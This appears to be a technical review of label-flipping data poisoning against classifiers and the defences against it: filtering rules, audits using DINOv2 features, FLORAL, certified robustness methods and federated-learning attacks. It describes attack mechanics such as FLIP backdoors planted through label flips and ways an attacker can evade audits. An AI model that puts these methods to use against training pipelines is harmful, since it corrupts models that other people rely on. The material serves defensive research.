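The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the developer keeps a quarter of the training set. EL2N is a standard rule that favours examples with large prediction errors. AUM keeps the examples whose labels the networks fit most easily during training.

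| Selection rule | No flips | 10% random flips | 10% chosen flips | 25% chosen flips | Wrong labels kept, 25% chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 25% |
| EL2N | 83.6% | 27.5% | 46.3% | 9.4% | 87% |
| AUM | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Rank variance | 87.3% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 7% |
| Average-rank score | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 4% |

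Rank variance can also set how often each example appears in training. All the data stay in use, but examples with a low score appear rarely and get more weight when they do. With 25% chosen flips, this method raised accuracy from 74.9% to 84.5%. DivideMix reached 84.8% on the same data but took 4.8 times as long.

The chosen flips in these experiments are a weak attack. Horváth and colleagues picked the examples with the largest gradients under a network trained on clean data, and gave each a random wrong label. These examples are mostly hard for the network to classify, so the method resembles the nearest-first rule, the least damaging strategy against SVMs. When the developer kept a random quarter of the data, flipping 10% of the labels this way did slightly less damage than flipping 10% at random.

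The method also assumes that wrong labels mostly have higher losses than correct ones in a briefly trained network, and BadLabel reverses this order. As a first attempt at evasion, Horváth and colleagues flipped the labels of the examples on which a network's confidence fluctuated most, and the defence still helped. They did not test data on the scale of ImageNet, or an attacker who knows the defender's networks or optimises the flips against the defender's training procedure.

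### Checking labels with features the attacker cannot change

Nearest-neighbour methods need a measure of similarity. For photographs, developers usually compare the internal features of a neural network, but if that network trained on the corrupted labels, its features have already adapted to them. Dey and Islam (2026) measured how much this matters in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*.

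FLIP is an attack that plants a backdoor using only label flips. A backdoored network works normally until an image contains a trigger, and then predicts a class the attacker chose. The attacker first trains networks on a copy of the data in which he has added the trigger to some images and relabelled them. He then searches for labels for the original images that would make a new network train in a similar way, and makes the flips that rank highest in this search. In the version studied, the trigger was a faint wave pattern and the attacker flipped 1,500 of CIFAR-10's training labels, or 3%.

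A targeted attack flipped labels so that the network would classify trucks with a trigger as deer. The network did so for 99.7% of those trucks, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

The defender sees the images and their labels but has no clean data and does not know which classes are involved. The defender can use DINOv2, a public image network that learned its features without labels. Dey and Islam scored each label by the share of the image's 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

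When the attack relabeled dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the network trained on the flipped labels and 0.967 with DINOv2 features. Features from the same kind of network trained on correct labels gave 0.995, so the poor result came from fitting the wrong labels.

They also tested a prototype audit, which averages the DINOv2 features of each class and checks whether an image is closer to another class's average than to its own. After each audit, they deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the network. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images, followed by the backdoor's success rate. SPECTRE is an older defence that searches the features of a network trained on the flipped labels.

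| Defence | Images deleted (truck attack / dog attack) | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.5% / 99.7% | 89.3% / 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 / 10,000 | 90.9% / 1.0% | 89.1% / 51.3% |
| Confident learning | 2,981 / 2,728 | 91.5% / 51.3% | 90.6% / 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2,981 / 2,728 | 92.0% / 8.6% | 90.5% / 53.6% |
| Prototypes | 2,981 / 2,728 | 92.3% / 0.2% | 92.0% / 25.7% |

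Confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype audit on the dog attack (0.959 against 0.951), but it left the backdoor far more effective. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, while the defender deletes only the few thousand ranked most suspicious. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a defence by the retrained network.

The flips in this attack are also fairly sparse. Of the 5,000 dogs in the training set, 1,416 (28%) had flipped labels, so a typical mislabelled dog still had more correctly labelled dogs around it than mislabelled ones. Dey and Islam counted how many images an attacker could relabel, one at a time, without most of their neighbours having a different label. An attacker could relabel 265 dogs as "cat" this way, but no trucks as "deer". They point out that the figure of 265 understates what an attacker can do, because nearby flips make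 each other harder to detect, as in the spam campaigns.

They then let the attacker choose his flips with full knowledge of the audit. When he tried to evade the prototype audit on the dog attack, it caught only 1.4% of his flips, while the nearest-neighbour audit caught 58.5% of the same flips. But evading detection made the backdoor much less effective. After the defender deleted 5% of the data, its success rate was between 14% and 24%, whichever audit the attacker tried to evade and whichever the defender used. Without the deletion, the rate was only four or five percentage points higher.

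This attacker could choose which labels to flip but did not choose their new classes or recompute the whole attack to account for the audit, so a more capable one might do better. Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, one network architecture and one flip rate. DINOv2 already separates CIFAR-10's classes very well, and they did not test medical scans or other images unlike its training data. They deleted suspicious images but never relabelled them, and did not test attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

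### The cost of changing correct labels

When few labels are wrong, even an accurate audit can flag more correct labels than wrong ones. If 3% of 50,000 labels are wrong, an audit that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones flags 1,350 wrong labels and 2,425 correct ones. Dey and Islam counted how many correctly labelled images each method had to delete to catch 90% of the flips.

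| Method | Trucks to deer | Dogs to cats |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
| Highest loss in the trained network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

Deleting a few thousand correctly labeled examples from a large data set may do little harm. In the truck attack, the prototype audit removed 2,981 images. Only 1,500 labels had been flipped, so at least 1,481 of the removed images had correct labels. The retrained network still came within half a point of the accuracy of a network trained on clean labels.

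Which correct examples a filter removes can matter more than how many. In Horváth and colleagues' test without flips, training on the quarter of the data selected by AUM gave accuracy seven points lower than training on a random quarter, whereas the average-rank score's selection gave accuracy 1.4 points lower. AUM keeps mostly easy examples, so the network trains on too few examples near the class boundaries. With chosen flips in 25% of the labels, the quarter selected by DivideMix's loss rule contained almost no wrong labels, but training on it gave only 77.4% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the average-rank score's selection.

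Relabelling is riskier than deletion because it can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Paudice and colleagues found that their relabelling rule slightly increased the error when there was no attack. They expected the damage to stay small because the rule should change similar shares of correct labels in both classes, which is plausible for their fairly balanced data sets. Trucks are rare in Dahme's vehicle recordings, so a correctly labelled truck that sounds somewhat like a car may have mostly cars as neighbours. The rule would then relabel it as a car, the same change that Dahme's attacker made.

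## Training against worst-case flips and certifying predictions

A developer can deliberately flip labels during training, instead of looking for flipped ones, so that the classifier depends less on any single label. This is a form of adversarial training, which for image classifiers involves training on slightly altered images. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* adapts this approach to labels in a method called FLORAL.

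FLORAL treats SVM training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The learner moves first by revealing its current weights αᵢ, and a simulated attacker responds with flips. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker finds the 2k examples with the highest αᵢ and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random.
2. The learner takes one gradient step that lowers the SVM's training objective on the flipped labels.
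3. The learner adjusts the weights so that each lies between 0 and C and the products of weight and label add up to zero, as an SVM requires.

The next round has a new set of flips, so the final classifier is a compromise between many versions of the labels.

The simulated attacker favors examples with a high αᵢ. If a real attacker has already flipped labels far from the boundary, those examples tend to end up on the wrong side with αᵢ = C, so the simulated attacker often picks them and flips their labels back. This probably explains why FLORAL repaired 25% to 35% of the wrong labels in the researchers' tests. When the labels are correct, the examples with a high αᵢ lie on the edge of the margin or inside it, so flipping them resembles the nearest-first rule, which did the least damage in earlier experiments.

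The table gives final accuracy on Moon, an artificial two-dimensional data set of 2,000 points. The attack flipped the labels of points far from a linear classifier's boundary. The corrected SVM uses the kernel correction for random noise, and relabelling uses the nearest-neighbour rule of Paudice and colleagues.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Corrected SVM | Relabelling | Neural network |
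|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

FLORAL was almost as accurate as a plain SVM on clean labels and nine points more accurate when 20% of the labels were flipped. The gain was much smaller on IMDB film reviews, where the SVMs used features from RoBERTa, a language model. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL's accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 85.8% for a plain SVM on the same features and 77.2% for RoBERTa itself. Most of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from the SVM rather than the game.

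The researchers also prove that the weights converge if they start close enough to an equilibrium of the game and the steps are small. The proof does not cover accuracy under attack. They report good results against ALFA, ALFA-tilt and the attack of Paudice and colleagues, but acknowledge that the defence may work less well in other attack scenarios.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction. For label flips, the certificate gives a certified radius, a number r such that the classifier would make the same prediction after any r changes to the training labels.

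Suppose a filter classifies an email by a vote of its five nearest training emails, and four of them are labelled "spam". After one flip the vote is at worst 3 to 2 for spam, and after two it can be 3 to 2 for legitimate. The true radius is therefore 1. A method that could only prove a radius of 0 would be correct but would underestimate the filter's robustness. A certificate is exact if it equals the true radius, and incomplete if it is only a lower bound. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the radius, so changing the prediction with four flips would show only that the radius is at most 3.

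The developer computes the radius from the labels received, which may already include flips. If the radius is 30 and the attacker flipped at most 30 labels, the original labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, because the classifier could have made the same mistake without an attack. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and that have a radius of at least r.

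### Smoothing over the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, produced the first certificates of this kind for individual predictions. Their starting point is a thought experiment in which a developer flips every training label with probability q, trains a classifier, records its prediction for one input, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier gives the most common prediction. If that prediction has a share p of the votes, it cannot change after r flips as long as

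r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

The proof compares the randomly flipped labels of the original training set with those of the attacked one. If q is high, the random flips hide most of the difference between the two, so the votes cannot differ much. With p = 0.99, the formula certifies no flips at q = 0.1, four at q = 0.3 and 19 at q = 0.4. But more noise also makes the trained classifiers worse, which lowers p.

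Training thousands of classifiers for every prediction would be impractical, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear classifiers trained by least squares. These classifiers score a new input with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend only on the features. Randomly flipping the labels makes this score a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff bound limits the probability that it falls on the other side of the threshold. The method needs no sampling, and its guarantee holds with certainty.

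Sampling could not have produced their best results. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, they used a noise level of q = 0.0001, at which certifying a prediction against 23 flips requires the losing class's share of votes to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. The smoothed classifier got 81.3% of the test images right with a certified radius of at least 23 flips. Against an ordinary network, simple attacks of 23 flips or fewer succeeded on more than 99% of the test images.

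On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images, smoothing lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%. On CIFAR-10, half the test images were classified correctly with predictions certified against 175 label flips, which is 0.35% of the 50,000 training labels.

A tighter calculation of the bound behind these certificates would certify about twice as many flips for the same p, but would take much longer. Like label audits, the certificates also require features that the flipped labels did not affect. Rosenfeld and colleagues took their features from networks trained on other classes or without labels.

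### Voting across separate parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a simpler argument that also applies to deep networks. The developer divides the training set into disjoint parts, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each flipped label lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

With 50 parts, suppose 34 classifiers vote "cat", 10 vote "dog" and six vote for other classes. The attacker does best by turning cat votes into dog votes, because each change cuts the lead of 24 by two. After 12 flips the vote is 22 to 22, so the certified radius is 12 if "cat" wins ties and 11 if "dog" does.

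This requires that flipping a label in one part not change any other part's classifier at all. Levine and Feizi therefore assign images to parts by sorting them by their pixel values, without using the labels, and fix the data order and random seed for each training run.

Using more parts allows a larger radius but leaves fewer labels for each classifier. The radius can never exceed half the number of parts. Levine and Feizi reduce the effect of having fewer labels by first learning features from all the images without labels, which they can do because the attacker cannot change the images. They then train each classifier on those features and its own part's labels. In the table, the median radius is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

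| Data set | Training examples | Parts | Clean accuracy, one classifier | Clean accuracy, vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
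| GTSRB | 39,209 | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier has only 50 labels, but the vote's accuracy is less than two percentage points lower than with 50 parts. An attacker who can also add or remove images is much harder to certify against. The classifiers could not share features under that threat. With 50 parts, their median radius on CIFAR-10 was nine changes, at a clean accuracy of 70.2%.

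The certified budgets are small compared with those in most attack experiments. A radius of 392 is 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 labels, while the attacks on deep networks often flipped 20% or more. But a radius of that size would cover some concentrated attacks. In the earlier example, 251 flips gave white cats a majority of wrong labels. If a photograph of a white cat gets 800 votes for "cat" and 150 for "dog", its radius is at least 324, so those flips could not change its predicted class. But half the test images have radii below the median, and unusual images are probably overrepresented among them.

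*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition aggregation by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true and the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit. Certificates several times as large could still be possible.

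### Solving the attack exactly

The attacks on SVMs described earlier only approximately solved the attacker's nested problem. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solve it exactly for small training sets. Their method, LabelCert, also applies to very wide neural networks.

The neural tangent kernel links the network to an SVM. For two inputs, it measures how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, averaged over random starting weights. As the layers become infinitely wide, training the network with a hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights gives the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel and no constant b. In that limit, a certificate for the SVM also holds for the network.

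LabelCert turns the nested problem into a single one in three steps:

1. It replaces "train the SVM" with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which every trained SVM satisfies.
2. It replaces each product of a weight and a label with a new variable. Since the label is −1 or +1 and the weight lies between 0 and C, a few linear inequalities can force this variable to equal the product.
3. It represents the remaining either-or conditions with variables that can only be 0 or 1.

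The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver looks for the flips within the budget that push one test example's score furthest towards the other class. If the score still has its original sign after those flips, no set of flips within the budget can change the prediction. Otherwise, those flips are a successful attack. The certificate is exact because no step involves an approximation.

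LabelCert's computing time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so it is practical for a few hundred labels at most. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and often learn from very few labels. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation data with 20 labels, the share of nodes that were both correct and certified against one flip was 79.1% for a design called APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a plain network that ignored the links.

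### When the weights do not depend on the labels

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, make the exact calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. Their first method, ScaLabelCert, uses an SVM with such a small C that every training example gets the maximum weight, whatever its label. This happens if

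C × (largest row sum of |k(xᵢ, xⱼ)|) ≤ 1,

where each row contains the kernel values between one training example and all of them. Under this condition, raising any αᵢ never makes the SVM's training objective worse, so all of them can go to the cap at C. The class of a new input x is then the sign of Σ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a vote in which each label counts in proportion to its example's similarity to x. This is the same classifier that the unhinged loss produces.

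The eight emails from earlier illustrate the certificate. The spam emails have scores of 2, 4, 9 and 10, and the legitimate ones have scores of −2, −4, −6 and −10. With a linear kernel and no constant b, the largest row sum is 10 × 47 = 470, so C must be at most 1/470. For a new email with a score of 1, the eight labels contribute 10, 10, 9, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2, for a total of 47. A flip reverses a contribution, so the attacker needs to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 23.5, half the total. The two largest add up to 20 and the three largest to 29. The smallest successful attack therefore uses three flips, and the exact radius is 2.

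Retraining leaves the weights fixed here, so if the largest contributions are chosen first, no other set of the same size can remove more of the total. The same greedy strategy failed against an ordinary SVM. The main work is sorting the contributions, which takes little time even for 50,000 labels.

The same calculation works for kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. Its predictions are also weighted sums of the labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this property for smoothing.

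With several classes, the attacker has to make some class c′ score higher than the originally predicted class. If a third class scores higher than both, the prediction has still changed, so comparing each class c′ with the originally predicted class alone still gives the exact radius for a single classifier.

### Counting the flips each part can withstand

Levine and Feizi's vote bound assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a classifier's vote, which is often far too pessimistic for a classifier trained on thousands of labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' second method, EnsembleCert, instead uses the number of flips that each classifier can withstand.

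Suppose that in the vote of 34 to 10, changing any vote takes three flips and "dog" wins ties. The attacker still has to turn 12 cat votes into dog votes, but this now takes 36 flips, so the certified radius rises from 11 to 35.

In practice, the number of flips needed to change a part's vote varies by part and by class. Turning one part's vote from "cat" to "dog" might take five flips and reduce the lead by two, while turning it to "frog" takes two flips and reduces the lead by one. The attacker needs the combination of vote changes that eliminates the lead with the fewest flips. Checking every combination could take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10 parts and 10 classes.

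EnsembleCert avoids this by considering one rival at a time and requiring it to overtake only the original winner, for the same reason as with a single classifier. Each part then has at most three useful options: keep its vote, switch to the rival, or switch from the winner to whichever class takes the fewest flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which a program can solve by going through the parts in turn and recording the fewest flips needed for each possible reduction in the winner's lead. The running time for each rival grows with the square of the number of parts.

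With several classes, finding the exact number of flips needed to move one part's vote to a specific class is still intractable. EnsembleCert uses lower bounds for these numbers, so its radius is valid but not always exact. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also computed upper bounds, which were nearly equal to the lower bounds.

On CIFAR-10, with kernel regression and λ = 100, the median radius was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, a reported gain of 26.5% from using fewer parts. With 10 parts, the vote bound could never certify more than five flips. On MNIST, with λ = 0.1, the median was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

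They conclude that strong certificates do not require a large number of parts, but this result depends on the classifiers. With a small λ, a few flips could change a classifier's vote even when its part was large, and the median radius rose with the number of parts. On CIFAR-10 the trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 parts also had a higher median radius on CIFAR-10, 392 flips at a clean accuracy of 89.0%. They took the median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified ones, which can only raise the median. The 26.5% gain is therefore over another ensemble of the same heavily regularized classifiers, not over the best earlier result. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show clean accuracy in plots and describe it as competitive.

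Dividing the training data among the classifiers in an ensemble may lower certified accuracy. In tests, a single classifier trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of classifier. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM with a small C still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas the vote bound cannot certify any prediction of a 1,000-part ensemble beyond 500 flips.

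### Networks of finite width

The exact results hold for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference between its output and the SVM's shrinks roughly in proportion to (ln w)/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. This rate does not establish how wide a particular network must be for its certificate to be reliable, and even a small difference could change a prediction close to the boundary.

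The CIFAR-10 networks were effectively linear classifiers on fixed features. They had one hidden layer with no nonlinear function, and their input features came from another network trained without labels. The certificate does not cover a deep network that learns its features from the labels.

For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried a method by Sosnin and colleagues that tracks the range of weights training could reach under any permitted attack. These ranges quickly become too wide to be useful, and ScaLabelCert certified far more on CIFAR-10. Even so, adding the finite-width results to EnsembleCert improved on the vote bound when there were few parts.

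### One set of flips for every prediction

Most of these certificates apply to each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose new flips for every test example. A real attacker usually corrupts the training set once. If 70% of test examples are correctly classified and certified for 100 flips, no single set of 100 flips can push accuracy on that test set below 70%, but the lowest accuracy such a set can cause may be much higher.

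A collective certificate counts how many predictions one shared set of flips can change. Suppose the predictions for ten test emails each depend on a different training label. Each prediction can be changed by one flip, so each has a radius of 0 and certified accuracy at one flip is zero. But a single flip can change at most one of the ten predictions, so a collective certificate would guarantee that at least nine stay the same.

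Sabanayagam and colleagues computed exact collective certificates by adding a yes-or-no variable for each test example to LabelCert's program. On the two-class Cora-ML data with four of the 20 labels flipped, the separate certificates covered no predictions for any of their graph networks. For every network they plotted, the collective certificates guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same. This percentage includes wrong predictions, so the certificates limit how many predictions an attacker can change but do not directly measure accuracy.

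The collective results also levelled off, unlike the separate ones. For a standard graph network, the guaranteed share fell from 86.4% at one flip to 55.6% at two and 46.8% at three, and did not change between four and five. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on several other data sets but could not explain them. Each additional test example makes the program harder to solve, so on real data they certified samples of 50 nodes at a time.

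## Malicious clients that flip labels in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with their owners. As Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note in *Back to the Drawing Board*, Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. The phones or companies that hold the data are the clients, and a central server coordinates them in rounds:

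1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, for example for one pass.
3. Each client sends back the change in the model's weights, called its update, but not the data.
4. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model.

The server never receives the clients' labels, so it cannot run the audits that developers use to find flipped labels in a central data set. The attacker is also more limited, because methods such as ALFA pick the most damaging examples from the whole training set, while a malicious client can change only its own data. Even if that data was assigned at random, the attacker can choose which class to mislabel and which label to give it. The attacker can also invent extra examples, because the server cannot check how much data a client has.

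### Relabelling one class

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly and at random among 50 clients, and five clients took part in each of 200 rounds. Every malicious client relabelled all its images of one class as another. For example, five malicious clients, 10% of the total, relabelled about 500 of the 5,000 dog images in CIFAR-10 as cats, which is 1% of all labels.

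The table shows how many percentage points of recall the mislabelled class lost. Recall is the share of a class's test images that the network classifies correctly.

| Flip | 2% of clients malicious | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs to cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trousers to dresses (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
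| Shirts to T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the network classified no dog images correctly, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The errors on dogs alone would have lowered it by 6.9 points, so improvements in other classes must have added back about three. Most of that gain probably came from cat images that the network had previously misclassified as dogs.

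The model misclassified every dog even though 60% of the dog images used for training still had the correct label. One possible reason is that a malicious client has no images labelled "dog", so a full pass of local training can almost remove the class from its copy of the model. The server then averages that copy with the others.

The attack hardly affected the eight classes not involved in a flip. With 10% malicious clients, their recall changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

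For coats relabelled as shirts with 4% malicious clients, Tolpegin and colleagues report a loss of about 10 points in their text but 7.2 in their table. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) repeats the higher figure.

The survey also describes attackers who use the global model to find the class whose features are closest to those of the class they want to mislabel, on the theory that similar classes are easier to confuse. Tolpegin and colleagues' results do not clearly support this. Without an attack, their network mistook 200 dogs for cats but only 16 airplanes for birds, yet relabelling airplanes as birds did the most damage of the three CIFAR-10 flips at most of the shares of malicious clients they tested.

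### Why late attacks do more damage

Only five clients take part in each round, so the share of wrong labels varies a good deal between rounds. If five of the 50 clients are malicious, about 58% of rounds include none of them and 35% include one. Malicious clients are the majority in about one round in 200.

Tolpegin and colleagues found that the network recovered quickly from an attack that stopped after round 75. By the end of training, its recall was about the same as without an attack, although a few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. When the attack started at round 75 instead, recall dropped sharply in rounds with several malicious clients and rose again when fewer took part.

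The final result therefore depends heavily on which clients take part in the last few rounds. The network recognised 57.5% of dogs when the last round included at least one malicious client, and 73.1% when it included none. For coats, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

An attacker can strengthen the attack by making his clients available more often than honest ones. Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. When at least 10% of clients were malicious and each place in a round went to a malicious client with probability 0.9, the average loss of recall after round 75 exceeded 20 points. The attacker needs enough clients to fill the places, so five phones can dominate a round of five clients but not one of several thousand.

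### Looking for malicious updates

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a way for the server to find the malicious clients. In a network's last layer, each class has its own set of weights. The server picks a class that an attacker might be mislabelling and, over many rounds, collects the part of each update that concerns that class's weights. It then plots each update as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most. The server repeats this for every class it wants to protect.

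In Tolpegin and colleagues' plots, malicious and honest updates formed separate groups, even when only one client in 50 was malicious. This makes sense because every malicious client pushes the same class's weights in the wrong direction. But the plots do not give a rate of missed attackers or false alarms, and the test was easy because all honest clients had similar data and the attackers flipped every image of the class without trying to hide. The researchers left uneven data and attackers who flip only some of their labels to later work.

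### Do realistic attackers control enough clients?

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random for each round. The chance that it picks none of the malicious ones is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33,

so about a third of rounds contain no malicious client. On average a round contains one, whose update has a weight of one tenth.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that even 10% is far too high a share of malicious clients to assume in systems with millions of clients. Earlier research often assumed 25%, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for an attacker who can only change data, still a million phones for Gboard. At that share, about 95% of rounds with 50 clients would include no malicious client. They also assume that the provider can keep out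 large numbers of fake accounts.

The attacker wants to lower overall accuracy and knows how the server combines the updates. He either flips labels by a fixed rule or trains his own network and gives each example the label to which that network assigns the lowest probability, much as BadLabel does. He also adds slightly altered copies of his data, because more mislabelled data produce a larger update. On CIFAR-10, each malicious client had 50,000 mislabelled images, while an honest client had about 50 images in total.

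With 0.1% malicious clients and plain averaging, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. The loss on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, is less clear because Shejwalkar and colleagues report two points in their introduction but about five in their detailed results.

Limiting how much data each client may contribute removed most of this damage. This resembles Bursztein's advice to cap the number of examples from each Gmail user. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the damage was negligible even with 1% malicious clients and a cap of 1,000 times the average amount of data.

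Shejwalkar and colleagues say this robustness arises because most rounds include no malicious client. But they also found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to attacks on data, so the low overall share of malicious clients seems to matter more than the sampling.

Tolpegin and colleagues' results conflict with this less than one might expect. The smallest share of malicious clients they tested, 2%, is 20 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit, and in the table above it changed recall by at most one point. The two groups also measured different kinds of damage. As with Dahme's trucks, a small loss of overall accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so misclassifying every example of a typical class would lower overall accuracy by less than two points.

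In systems with only a few dozen clients, such as hospitals or banks, one malicious client is already several percent of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would take over such a client, because these organisations have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. They assume instead that the attacker is one of the customers or patients whose data the organisations hold. Under this assumption, they found attacks on data completely ineffective, even against plain averaging.

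### One mislabelled sandal

In their review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) call label flipping simple but effective. When discussing backdoors, however, they cite a counterargument that averaging may dilute the effect of mislabelled data until the attack fails. The evidence for this comes from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* by Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), who tested a much narrower attack.

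In one experiment, ten clients in each round trained a network on Fashion-MNIST. One malicious client tried to make the network classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker by adding up to 1,000 copies of that picture with the wrong label to its training data. The attack had no effect on the final model. The other clients held thousands of correctly labelled sandals, and their updates would have pulled the prediction for that picture back towards "sandal".

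This result is consistent with that of Tolpegin and colleagues, whose malicious clients relabelled a whole class. Even then, recall for dogs fell by only about eight points when 10% of clients were malicious, so most dog pictures would still have received the right label.

Bhagoji and colleagues' attack succeeded when the malicious client tampered with its update directly. Multiplying the harmful part of the update by ten cancels the effect of averaging over ten clients. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot scale his update this way, although adding extra examples to his data has a similar but weaker effect.

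### Averages that ignore outliers

Suppose five clients report changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −4 to one weight, and the last client is malicious. If the server takes a plain average, the result is 0.08, so the malicious client has cancelled nearly all of the change reported by the other four. The server can instead use a rule that gives extreme updates less influence.

The median of the five numbers is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.0. Norm-bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. With a limit of 1.5, the −4 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.58.

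Krum chooses one client's whole update and discards the others. If the server expects f malicious clients among n, it adds up each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. Here n = 5 and f = 1, so each update has two neighbours. The totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 9.9, and Krum picks the update 1.0, whose total is 0.2. Multi-Krum repeats the selection to choose several updates and averages them.

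These rules can lower accuracy when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Ensemble with certified predictions | 74.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

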